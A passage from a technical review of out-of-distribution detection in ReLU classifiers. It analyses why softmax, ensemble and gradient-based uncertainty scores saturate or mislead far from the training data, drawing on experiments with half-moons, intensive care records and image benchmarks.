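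The equality holds because differentiation is linear, and the inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the norm is convex. Under the corrected condition, every term on the right decays exponentially, at a rate $\delta_k$ set by the lead of network k's steepest logit. The smallest $\delta_k$ therefore determines the rate for the whole average, so one slowly saturating network can keep the average changing long after the others have saturated.

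The class variance follows with little extra work. Differentiating its definition gives

$$\nabla_x \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{CK}\sum_c\sum_k \big(p_c^{(k)} - \bar p_c\big)\,\nabla_x p_c^{(k)}$$

The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 and cannot offset the shrinking gradient next to it.

For the predictive entropy, the difficulty is again the factor $\log \bar p_c$ in the gradient, which is unbounded if no network favors class c. The formula for the input gradient in the previous section implies that $\|\nabla_x p_c\| \le R\,p_c$, where R is the greatest distance between two rows of V. The same bound holds for the mean $\bar p_c$, with the largest R among the K networks. The product of $\log \bar p_c$ and $\nabla_x \bar p_c$ therefore tends to zero as $\bar p_c$ does, so the logarithm does not stop the gradient from vanishing. Mutual information is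 a difference of entropies, so its gradient vanishes as well.

The scores converge along the path without any condition on V. In the last region, every logit is a straight-line function of distance, so the softmax always has a limit. Classes that tie for the largest slope keep fixed shares of the probability, and the other classes' probabilities go to zero. All four scores are continuous functions of these probabilities, so they converge too. A tie affects only the value they converge to and, as in the counterexample, the gradient with respect to the other features.

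### Ten networks, ten votes

Without ties, each network ends up with almost all its probability on one class, so averaging the predictions amounts to counting votes. If $n_c$ of the K networks favor class c, then $\bar p_c$ tends to $n_c/K$. For ten networks and two classes, the possible limits are:

| Vote | Maximum probability | Class variance | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
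|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9:1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 8:2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7:3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 6:4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 5:5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

So a fixed score is not necessarily a confident one. An ensemble can remain as uncertain as possible at any distance, provided that its members split evenly. (An average over a continuous Gaussian distribution of weights can also have a limiting confidence below 1.)

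Entropy and mutual information coincide because their difference, the average entropy of the individual networks, tends to zero. All remaining uncertainty then counts as epistemic, however noisy the labels are.

With two classes, all four scores also rank the votes in the same order, so exchanging one for another doesn't change how a detector ranks distant inputs. With three or more classes, the order can differ. A 5:5:0 vote looks more uncertain than a 6:2:2 vote by maximum probability (0.5 against 0.6) but less uncertain by entropy (0.693 against 0.950).

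Monte Carlo dropout adds some randomness. If 70% of possible dropout patterns favor the first class, ten passes give a 7:3 vote on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 votes. Two evaluations of the same distant input can therefore give clearly different scores, unless they use the same dropout patterns.

### What distance does to the score

Suppose ten networks take one input feature x. In seven of them, the first logit exceeds the second by 2 + x. In the other three, the gap is 2 − 0.5x. All ten agree at x = 0, where we suppose the training data lie.

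| x | Mean probability of first class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.426 | 0.206 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.610 |
| 200 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Both uncertainty scores, entropy and mutual information, rise as the three networks change their predicted class, then level off. An input at 200 scores no higher than one at 20, although it is ten times further away. A detector could still flag both inputs, and mutual information would be the better score to use, because ambiguous inputs near the data can have higher entropy than these two (up to 0.693) but little mutual information.

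If all ten networks had the gap x + 2, the entropy would fall from 0.365 to almost zero, and the distant input would look safer than the training data. How often this happens depends on how diverse the networks are. If each network independently predicted the same class on 90% of distant inputs, all ten would predict it on about 35% of them. At 99%, all ten would predict it on about 90%. Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to be independent, so unanimous predictions are probably more common than this.

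A network's vote depends only on the direction of travel, not on the starting point. Let $f^\circ$ be the network with all its added constants (the b's) set to zero. ReLU units preserve positive scaling, so dividing the input and all the constants by s also divides the output by s. Hence

$$\frac{f(x_0 + su)}{s} \;\to\; f^\circ(u) \quad \text{as } s \to \infty$$

The entries of $f^\circ(u)$ are the slopes of the logits far along the path, and the class with the largest slope gets the network's vote. In the toy network, for the direction (1, 0), both hidden units output 1 and the logits have slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, so the second class wins, as it did when only the first feature grew. Computing an ensemble's votes far along the path this way takes one pass per network and no extreme inputs.

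In two dimensions, the votes therefore split the distant part of the plane into wedges. If the decision boundaries of two networks run to infinity in directions that differ by 5 degrees, the networks disagree in a wedge that covers 1.4% of all directions and agree on either side of it. More networks with slightly different boundaries produce more wedges, but the uncertain area remains small unless the boundaries point in quite different directions.

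This affects the detection of corrupted data. Suppose an error multiplies one positive feature by a huge factor in every patient's record. The corrupted records all move in the same direction, so without ties they all get the same vote and the same uncertainty score. The AUROC for separating them from the genuine records is then the share of genuine records with a lower uncertainty score. This share is close to 0 if the vote is unanimous and can be close to 1 if it is evenly split. If the feature takes both signs, as it does after standardisation, there are two directions and two scores.

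### The half-moons experiment

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with the half-moons data from the previous section, comparing a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary ensemble and an anchored ensemble. In an anchored ensemble, a penalty during training pulls each network's weights towards its own random anchor point, which tends to keep the networks different from one another. They also tried Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight and samples networks from these distributions, but left it out because an extensive search found no suitable settings.

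| Model | Score in the main comparison | Open-ended areas of constant uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Maximum softmax probability | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Mutual information | Yes |
| Ensemble | Class variance | Yes |
| Anchored ensemble | Mutual information | Less apparent |

All four had open-ended areas where the gradient of the score approached zero, and the familiar ridges of large gradient crossed these areas along the decision boundaries.

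With K networks, the votes turn the ridges into a set of terraces. When a path crosses one network's boundary, that network's vote switches and the mean probability changes by 1/K. The score is flat on both sides of the boundary. More diverse networks spread the steps over a larger area.

Each model in the main comparison uses a different uncertainty score, so the table can't show which model is best. Additional plots show some of the missing combinations of model and score. For predictive entropy, the band of high uncertainty was wider and fuzzier with an ensemble, and wider still with an anchored ensemble, but regions of constant certainty remained in both. Class variance barely changed across the plane except in the anchored ensemble.

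The results for mutual information are harder to interpret. Ulmer and Cinà describe it as lowest around the training data, with a tube of low values extending into regions without data. This description is incomplete, because mutual information is also low wherever the averaged prediction is nearly certain. They also give its plotting range as 4 to 5, although with two classes it can't exceed 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The range may be a misprint, or the plotted quantity may not be mutual information as they define it. Either way, these plots are weak evidence that mutual information or anchoring solves the problem.

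The experiment confirms that trained networks, not only hand-built ones, produce flat areas and ridges. It doesn't measure OOD detection, since it has no set of OOD points to detect, and the AUROC values given with the plots measure how well the two moons are told apart. The plots also cover a finite region, so they can't establish what happens in the limit. With two features, a plot can show every direction at once, but real data may have hundreds of features and may shift along only a few unusual directions. How often an ensemble's votes split along those directions would have to be measured.

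### Intensive care patients

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) had already tested such models on medical records in *Trust Issues*. They used MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of intensive care patients, to train models to predict death from features based on 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature.

The classifiers were logistic regression, a single network with and without recalibrated probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and three kinds of ensemble: ordinary, anchored and bootstrapped (each network gets its own random resample of the data). An autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, which model the patients' features instead of the outcome, served as comparisons. Most of the classifiers predicted death about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85 on both databases, but Bayes by Backprop reached only 0.61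 to 0.63.

One of their three tests closely matches the theorem. They picked a feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the corrupted records from the originals. They averaged the AUROCs over 100 features per model. A useful detector should do better as the corruption gets more extreme. Most of the classifiers did worse, with AUROCs falling far below 0.5, because their predictions tended to become more confident as the records became more extreme.

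Mostly unanimous votes would produce this result. For any one feature, the AUROC should eventually level off, so the continued decline in the average probably means larger factors pushed more features into saturation. Logistic regression followed the same pattern, even though it has no ReLU units. This also fits the derivation, because logistic regression is a single affine function followed by a sigmoid, so it saturates along any feature with a nonzero weight.

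The autoencoder, the principal component method, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop did not follow the trend. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that anchoring makes the networks more diverse, so that their confident regions overlap less. This is compatible with Theorem 1, since an anchored ensemble's score also converges, but possibly to a high level. They attribute the result for Bayes by Backprop to underfitting, which is plausible given how poorly it predicted death. If the model detects corrupted records only because it has learned little about patients, it would not be much use in a hospital.

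The other two tests use real patients, without values thousands of times too large. In one, the researchers removed a clinical group from the training data and checked whether the models flagged its members as unusual. On MIMIC-III, every method, including the two that model the features directly, failed on every group except newborns. Newborns differed significantly from the other patients on 70% of the features. Elective admissions differed significantly on 64%, but the models still failed to detect them.

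Theorem 1 does not explain these failures, because the patients are not far from the data in the theorem's sense. Ulmer and colleagues' explanation is that many of the groups seem to be scattered among the remaining patients, even though the groups' feature values differ on average. If so, no score that depends on distance from the training data would separate them well.

They illustrate the danger with emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III. The models were barely better than chance at detecting that this group was unfamiliar, and most predicted its deaths with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for elective admissions. But some of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, because emergency and urgent cases make up 87% of the patients and removing them left only the elective 13% for training.

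The last test treated one whole database as OOD for models trained on the other. The two methods that model the features did best in both directions. Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble also did comparatively well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. *Trust Issues* therefore attributes the success of these last two to quirks of the training data and the particular weights rather than to a reliable ability to detect the shift.

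Yet all the classifiers except Bayes by Backprop predicted death at the new hospitals with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91, at least as high as on the database they were trained on. An alarm would have correctly signalled the change of data source, but it would have cast doubt on predictions that still ranked patients well.

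## How far the result reaches for images, other activations and normalisation layers

Hein and colleagues point out that Theorem 3.1 doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded by the file format. If they run from 0 to 1, every image lies in a box with one dimension per value, and no straight path can continue forever inside it. Laboratory values aren't bounded in this way, so a typing error can make one a thousand times too large. The theorem also doesn't cover networks without a softmax, or those with smooth activations or layer normalisation (a rescaling computed separately for each input), both of which are common.

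### Images inside their box

In the scaling test described earlier, noise images reached 99.9% confidence after moderate scaling. But random noise can be scaled up by almost nothing before it leaves the box. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the largest of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1 is typically about 0.9997, so even a factor of 1.001 usually produces an invalid image.

Hein and colleagues therefore repeated the test and projected the scaled images back into the box, which sets every value above 1 to exactly 1. For normally trained networks, the results were:

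| Training data | Median scale factor | Values set to the maximum | Images above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column is not from their paper. It is the share of uniform random numbers that exceed 1 after multiplication by the median factor α, which is 1 − 1/α. (Networks trained against overconfidence had far fewer overconfident predictions after projection.)

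A network can therefore be highly confident about meaningless images that lie inside the box. The theorem doesn't explain this result, though, because a projected image no longer lies on the straight path that the theorem describes. The test also covers a narrow kind of image. A typical projected CIFAR-10 image has nearly 90% of its values at the maximum, so it looks almost entirely white, with some specks.

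High confidence is possible at such modest distances because it doesn't require a large gap between logits. With ten classes, if the other nine logits are equal, 99.9% confidence requires the largest logit to exceed them by log(999 × 9), or about 9.1. Within one linear region, moving every feature by at most ε can change the gap between two logits by up to ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $v_i - v_j$. If those entries have an average absolute value of 0.01, moving 3,072 features by 0.3 each can change the gap by up to 9.2.

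To search for such changes, Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise images and altered each value by at most 0.3 to maximise the confidence. This raised the average confidence of the normally trained networks from between 0.46 and 0.83 to 1.000 on all four datasets.

None of this follows from the theorem. The last linear region on a path may begin outside the box, or the path may leave the box before the logit gap has grown much. The logit gaps are also bounded inside the box, so the confidence there can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

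The link between confidence and gradients does hold inside the box. The formula for the input gradient implies that the winning class k satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x p_k\| \le R\,p_k(1 - p_k)$$

at any input, where R is the greatest distance between the gradients of two logits there. At 99.9% confidence the bound is about 0.001R. At 95% it is 0.0475R, almost a fifth of its peak value of 0.25R. The projected images in the last column therefore needn't have vanishing gradients, even though the network is confident about them.

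### Unfamiliar photographs often lower the confidence

Most unfamiliar images are not scaled noise. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use "far from the training data" to mean images from an unfamiliar dataset, with pixel values in the normal range. They report that plain softmax confidence detects such images with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

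They explain this with the features z in the last hidden layer. Ignoring the added constant, the logit of class i is

$$f_i = \|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights for that class and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $w_i$ and z. A trained network's filters respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images mostly lack these patterns, so their features tend to be smaller. A smaller $\|z\|$ shrinks all the logits and lowers the confidence, just as a higher temperature would.

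The arrangement of the classes also affects OOD detection. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in various configurations, trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The network classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly in every configuration, but the AUROC was high only if the weight vectors pointed in evenly spread directions or the network could learn them freely. In further tests, overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images caused more detection failures than extrapolation did.

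In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that predictions for high-dimensional inputs drift towards the best constant prediction, the one that minimises the training loss if the input is ignored. For a classifier, this is the distribution of classes in the training data, which usually has high entropy. Across eight datasets, they found that predictions were closer to this constant when a small separate model could more easily distinguish the test data from the training data.

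Their explanation also involves smaller features. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rotating the images or adding noise shrank the signal in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the added constants (the b's). When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the best constant prediction. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they can't yet characterise when the drift occurs.

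These findings are compatible with Theorem 3.1, because an unfamiliar pattern can shrink the gap between logits even though scaling the input enlarges it. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 10 on a familiar image and a gap of 1 on an unfamiliar image of similar brightness. Its confidence on the unfamiliar image is 73%. Multiplying that image by 10 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. But the box limits how much an image can be scaled, so the theorem is a poor guide to how confident a network will be on ordinary photographs.

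### Other piecewise affine components

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Hein and colleagues include it in their theorem because the network is still affine on each region. With a slope of 0.01, the activation matrices contain 1 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0.

The change does affect regions where every ReLU is off. The toy network from earlier assigns both classes a probability of 0.5 at (−100, 0) and everywhere further out in that direction. With leaky units, its logit gap is 0.99 at (−100, 0) and 9.99 at (−1,000, 0), so the first class's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. Leaky units remove one of the few regions where a ReLU network stays uncertain at any distance.

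Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch. It is linear as long as the position of the largest value in each patch stays the same. The conditions for this are linear inequalities, so they divide the existing regions into a finite number of smaller convex regions.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit with a mean m and a variance v. At test time, these are stored values from training, so the operation is

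$$z \mapsto \gamma\,\frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All of these numbers are fixed, so one can absorb the whole operation into the weights and constants of the layer before it. Hein and colleagues don't mention batch normalisation, but their theorem covers it for this reason. The argument fails if a practitioner leaves the layer in training mode, because it then uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and each prediction depends on the other inputs.

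### Smooth activations

The GELU activation is $t\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The simplest form of Swish, also called SiLU, is $t/(1 + e^{-t})$. Both are common in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that GELU and Swish behave like the ReLU for large inputs, although they use this result for regression.

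A short argument, which appears in neither paper, extends the softmax result. GELU never differs from max(0, t) by more than 0.17, and Swish never by more than 0.28. Compare a GELU network with a ReLU network that has the same weights:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit's output differs by at most 0.17.
2. Each later layer multiplies the existing differences by fixed weights and adds at most 0.17 per unit. The ReLU itself never enlarges a difference.
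3. After finitely many layers, each logit therefore differs by at most some constant D, no matter how far away the input is.

If one logit in the ReLU network leads the others by at least δs + g after a distance s, the same logit in the GELU network leads by at least δs + g − 2D. Its probability therefore approaches 1 at the same exponential rate. The slope of GELU stays between about −0.13 and 1.13, so the logit gradients are bounded and the probability gradients also vanish exponentially. As before, this requires only that the ReLU network has a unique largest slope along the path.

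The measurements in *Exactness at Inference* fit this. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but in 14 of 15 GELU networks trained to reproduce x², the output grew without limit in both directions because some units were flat on the left and others on the right. In the remaining network, all the input weights were positive, so every unit was flat on the left.

Tanh behaves differently because its output stays between −1 and 1. Far along a path, each unit in the first layer settles near one of these values unless its weight vector is orthogonal to the path's direction. The slope of tanh at input $t$ is at most $4e^{-2|t|}$, so the gradient vanishes exponentially inside the network, with or without a softmax.

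The logits stay bounded too, but confidence can still be high. If ten tanh units each contribute up to 1 to the gap between two logits, the gap can reach 10, which gives a confidence of 99.995%. The output can also level off outside the range of the training targets. *Exactness at Inference* includes a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded like tanh, trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training target was 9.

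### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the values $z_j$ in a layer with their own mean μ and standard deviation σ, computed afresh for each input:

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Far along a path in a ReLU network, each $z_j$ is a constant plus a slope times the distance s. Unless all the slopes are equal, both the numerator and σ grow in proportion to s, so the normalised values approach fixed numbers. If no connection bypasses the normalisation, everything computed from these values, including the logits, is bounded, and the softmax probabilities approach limits strictly between 0 and 1.

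With layer normalisation, the input gradient still vanishes, but much more slowly. Ziomek and colleagues write out the derivative of layer normalisation, which contains a factor of 1/σ. Since σ grows in proportion to s, the input gradient generally falls like 1/s, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves.

Suppose a layer has the three values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$, and the gap between two logits is three times the first normalised value. With $x_2 = 1$:

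| $x_1$ | Confidence | Size of derivative with respect to $x_2$ | Size of derivative with respect to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.970 | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.975 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.975 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Moving ten times further away divides the derivative with respect to $x_2$ by about ten, whereas in the softmax example without normalisation, moving from x = 1 to x = 10 divided the gradient by about 50 million. The derivative along the path, with respect to $x_1$, falls like 1/s², so the total remaining change is finite and the uncertainty scores still converge. The energy score also converges, so it no longer falls without limit, but it stops carrying information about distance.

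Layer normalisation therefore prevents the most extreme confidence but does not make the network sensitive to distance. In the example, confidence stays at 97.5% however far away the input is, and it could easily be higher in a trained network.

Ziomek and colleagues prove a stronger result for infinitely wide, fully connected regression networks trained to convergence on the squared error. If such a network has at least one layer normalisation, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a finite bound at every input. Without layer normalisation, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

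They also show that no single bound covers every set of weights that minimises the training loss, even for networks with layer normalisation. The outputs of such a network are still bounded once its weights are fixed, but the bound depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds.

Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in the target, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins within the training size range, the figures were nearly equal, at 59–60% and 58%. Bounded predictions helped here, but the researchers caution that such predictions would be wrong wherever the true trend continues beyond the training range.

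### Transformers

*Exactness at Inference* argues that transformers have the same limits as piecewise affine networks because every block contains a feed-forward network. It doesn't measure this on a transformer, and its argument leaves out the other components. Attention, which combines information from different positions, computes its weights from products of pairs of vectors. Without normalisation or added constants, multiplying all the vectors by s multiplies these products by s². A network with attention isn't piecewise affine, so the proof that a path ends in one linear region doesn't apply to it.

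Standard transformers also normalise the vectors that reach the output layer, so the analysis of layer normalisation describes their logits better than Theorem 3.1 does. Some newer designs replace the normalisation with a scaled tanh, which Ziomek and colleagues mention as effective in large transformers. The tanh also bounds the features, but if it saturated, gradients would again vanish exponentially.

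The idea of distance doesn't suit text, because the input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a word can't be multiplied by 1,000. Kang and colleagues included DistilBERT, a small transformer, in their tests, using a dataset of Amazon reviews. Its predictions also moved towards the best constant prediction on less familiar text.

### Regression

A ReLU network that predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, has no softmax to saturate, so its gradient stays constant far from the data. The proof mentioned earlier, from *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), covers trained two-layer networks.

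Ensembles then behave very differently from those in classification. If the output of network k is $m_k s + c_k$ far along a path, the variance across the ensemble is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m)\,s^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, c)\,s + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

This follows from the definition of variance. Unless all the slopes $m_k$ are equal, the variance of the predictions grows with the square of the distance s. For example, if five networks have slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and no constant terms, the standard deviation of their predictions is 1.4 at s = 10 and 14 at s = 100, so the spread clearly shows that the input is far away. If the same five outputs were logit gaps in a two-class problem, every network would be more than 99.999998% confident at s = 10. The mutual information would be practically zero even though the outputs differ just as much, because the softmax maps them all to nearly the same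 probability.

Even if an ensemble's variance grows with distance from the training data, it may not reflect the size of the error. One GELU network in *Exactness at Inference*, trained on x², predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. In an ensemble of such networks, the standard deviation would grow linearly with distance while the error grew quadratically, so the standard deviation would increasingly underestimate the error. But if the true relationship is linear, the predictions can be accurate far beyond the data.

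Layer normalisation keeps each network's output bounded, so the ensemble's variance stops growing too. A practitioner who adds it for stability may therefore lose the growing disagreement between networks that would have flagged a distant input.

With images, regression networks may never reach the range where the output grows. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict both a value and its variance, and the predicted variance rose as the images became less familiar. With very many input features, the function that determines what an infinitely wide ReLU network learns is almost constant until the inputs become quite large, which Ziomek and colleagues suggest as a reason why outputs can stay nearly constant. Many unfamiliar images may therefore not be far enough away for linear growth to begin.

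### Categorical features

Ulmer and Cinà note that reasoning in the limit doesn't work for categorical or ordinal features. A patient's blood type, for example, has no extreme values. For such features, they suggest that one would have to compare the training distribution with the new one directly.

Networks usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. A shift can mean an unusual combination of categories or a category that never occurred in training. The input for a new category was zero in every training example. The derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is a multiple of the weight's input, so the weights for the new category received no updates from the data. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

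The members of an ensemble have different starting weights, so they may give different outputs for the new category, which would raise the mutual information. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single set of weights, so it lacks this source of disagreement. An ensemble also lacks it if weight decay has removed the starting values, and its networks then give the same output for the new category as for a blank field. This effect is inferred from how training works and has not been measured. Its size would depend on the starting weights and the length of training.

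Many medical records mix categories with measurements. If only one measurement grows, the categories affect where the path starts but not its direction. Once the measurement is huge, a ReLU classifier's prediction depends only on that direction, unless two logits tie for the largest slope. An extreme laboratory value therefore leads to the same prediction for every patient, whatever their sex, blood type or reason for admission.

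## Uncertainty scores computed from gradients

Scores computed from a classifier's output stop changing far from the data because the softmax saturates. A gradient with respect to the weights also depends on the features inside the network, so it might keep changing where the output doesn't. Whether it does depends on which label is used in place of the unknown correct one. The best-known gradient scores still make distant inputs look familiar, some because the gradient vanishes and others because it grows. These scores can work well on ordinary images, but much of what they measure can be obtained without computing a gradient.

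### A label, a loss and a norm

A gradient score uses the machinery of training without changing any weights. For a test input x, the procedure is:

1. Run the network to get the class probabilities p and the feature vector h, which holds the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Choose a label y. It can put all its weight on one class or spread it over several, as long as its C entries add up to one.
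3. Compute the cross-entropy loss $L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c$ and backpropagate it, which means applying the chain rule backwards through the layers to get the derivative for each weight.
4. Reduce these derivatives to a single number, usually a norm, and compare it with a threshold.

For the weights W of the last layer, the gradient is easy to work out by hand. The logits are $f = Wh + b$, and $\log p_c = f_c - \log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is $p_c - y_c$. Each weight multiplies one feature and adds the result to one logit, which gives

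$$\nabla_W L = (p - y)\,h^\top, \qquad \|\nabla_W L\|_1 = \|p - y\|_1\,\|h\|_1$$

The norm here is the sum of absolute values. It is the product of two factors, one that depends on the output and the label and one that depends on the features.

Suppose the input moves away from the data along a path where the logit of class k has the largest slope, so that $p_k$ approaches 1 exponentially fast. If y is the predicted class, the first factor is $2(1 - p_k)$. It shrinks exponentially while the features grow at most linearly with distance, so the gradient vanishes. If y is uniform, with 1/C for every class, the first factor approaches $2(1 - 1/C)$, or 1.8 for ten classes. The gradient then grows with the features, which must grow because fixed features would produce fixed logits.

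In the toy network, the norm at (1, 2) is 0.48 with the predicted label and 1.52 with the uniform label. At (10, 20), it is about 10⁻¹¹ with the predicted label and 29 with the uniform label.

Earlier layers behave in much the same way. Within a linear region, backpropagation multiplies p − y by fixed matrices and then by the layer's inputs. The gradient therefore vanishes in every layer when y is the predicted label, and generally grows when y is the uniform label. Layer normalisation just before the output makes the last-layer gradient level off instead, with either label.

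### Large gradients as a sign of novelty

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) use the predicted class as the label when computing the gradient, and interpret a large gradient as "re-learning stress" (*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*). In the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Rottmann describes the guiding question as how much the network would have to relearn if its prediction were true.

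They trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and summarised each gradient by its norm, its largest and smallest entries and similar statistics. For telling correct classifications from errors, the Euclidean norm had an AUROC of 0.978, practically the same as entropy (0.977). On unfamiliar images it did slightly worse than entropy:

| Unfamiliar images | Gradient norm (AUROC) | Entropy (AUROC) |
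|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| Uniform noise | 0.911 | 0.935 |

This result is unsurprising given the last-layer formula. With the predicted label, the norm is $2(1 - p_k)\|h\|_1$, which is one minus the maximum softmax probability, scaled by the size of the features.

Oberdiek and colleagues also fed the entropy and the gradient statistics from all layers into a second classifier. When this classifier was a small neural network trained only on digits, it detected five kinds of unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.960 for entropy alone. Adding 200 images from each of three of the five kinds to its training set raised its AUROC to 0.966. A linear classifier trained only on digits did better than entropy on letters (0.893 against 0.884) but not on the CIFAR-10 photographs. So the gradients may contain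 information that entropy lacks, but the gain is small and partly depends on knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a label that the network has never encountered, with a 1 for every class. They reason that the network only has to connect existing features to this label when an image is familiar, but must also learn new features when it is unfamiliar, which requires a larger update. In a network trained on MNIST digits, the gradients were much smaller for digits than for four sets of colour images.

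The entries of an all-ones label don't sum to one, so they use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If a sigmoid σ turns each logit into a probability, as is usual with this loss, the derivative with respect to logit c is $(\sigma(f_c) - 1)/C$. This derivative approaches zero when the logit is very high and −1/C when it is very low. Far from the data, the last-layer gradient therefore vanishes if every logit rises and grows if at least one logit falls. In the toy network, it shrinks from 0.32 at (1, 2) to 0.000007 at (10, 20), but grows from 1 at (1, −1) to 10 at (10, −10). With many classes, at least one logit will probably fall in most directions, so this score is more likely than most to flag a distant input.

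Lee and AlRegib compute the squared norm of the gradient for each set of weights and train a small network on these numbers to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, rather than applying a threshold to the norm. The small network's AUROCs were between 0.932 and 0.999 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.997 for those trained on SVHN. But it was trained on 40% of the test images in each pair of datasets, so it had already seen examples of the unfamiliar images it was supposed to detect. Huang and colleagues repeated the method with random noise in place of those examples, and its FPR95 was 15 points higher than that of their own score.

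The same concern applies to a second test, which used corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was above 0.99 even for the mildest snow, haze and blur. On traffic signs, it was only 0.50, or chance level, for the mildest noise. Such different results on barely visible changes suggest that the second network may have learned something specific to CIFAR-10.

### Large gradients as a sign of familiarity

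Huang and colleagues' score, GradNorm, is the sum of the absolute values of the last layer's gradient, computed with the uniform label. They treat a large gradient as a sign that the input is familiar, the reverse of Lee and AlRegib's reading. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, point out this conflict but describe the two methods as using the same loss. The losses are in fact different, which partly resolves the conflict.

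Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image one logit of 10 and nine of 0, gives an unfamiliar image ten logits of 0, and produces features of the same size for both. With the uniform label, the output factor of the gradient is 1.8 for the familiar image and 0 for the unfamiliar one. With the all-ones label and binary cross-entropy, it is 0.45 for the familiar image and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one. Near the training data, a larger gradient can therefore indicate a familiar image with the uniform label and an unfamiliar image with the all-ones label.

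On the ImageNet benchmark, where the unfamiliar images come from four other photograph collections, GradNorm clearly outperformed the alternatives that Huang and colleagues tried:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| GradNorm, all layers | 69.4% | 0.811 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 54.7% | 0.863 |

Gradients from the last layer alone worked better than gradients from the whole network, and they also take little compute. The choice of label mattered a lot too, since replacing the uniform label with the predicted one raised the FPR95 by 48 points on one of the four datasets. Larger networks did worse. The largest of the five had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.846 for the best.

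Like the energy score, GradNorm wrongly makes the inputs farthest from the data look the most familiar. The toy input (10, 20) scores 19 times higher than (1, 2). A second threshold could catch such inputs, as with the energy score.

### Feature norm times output term

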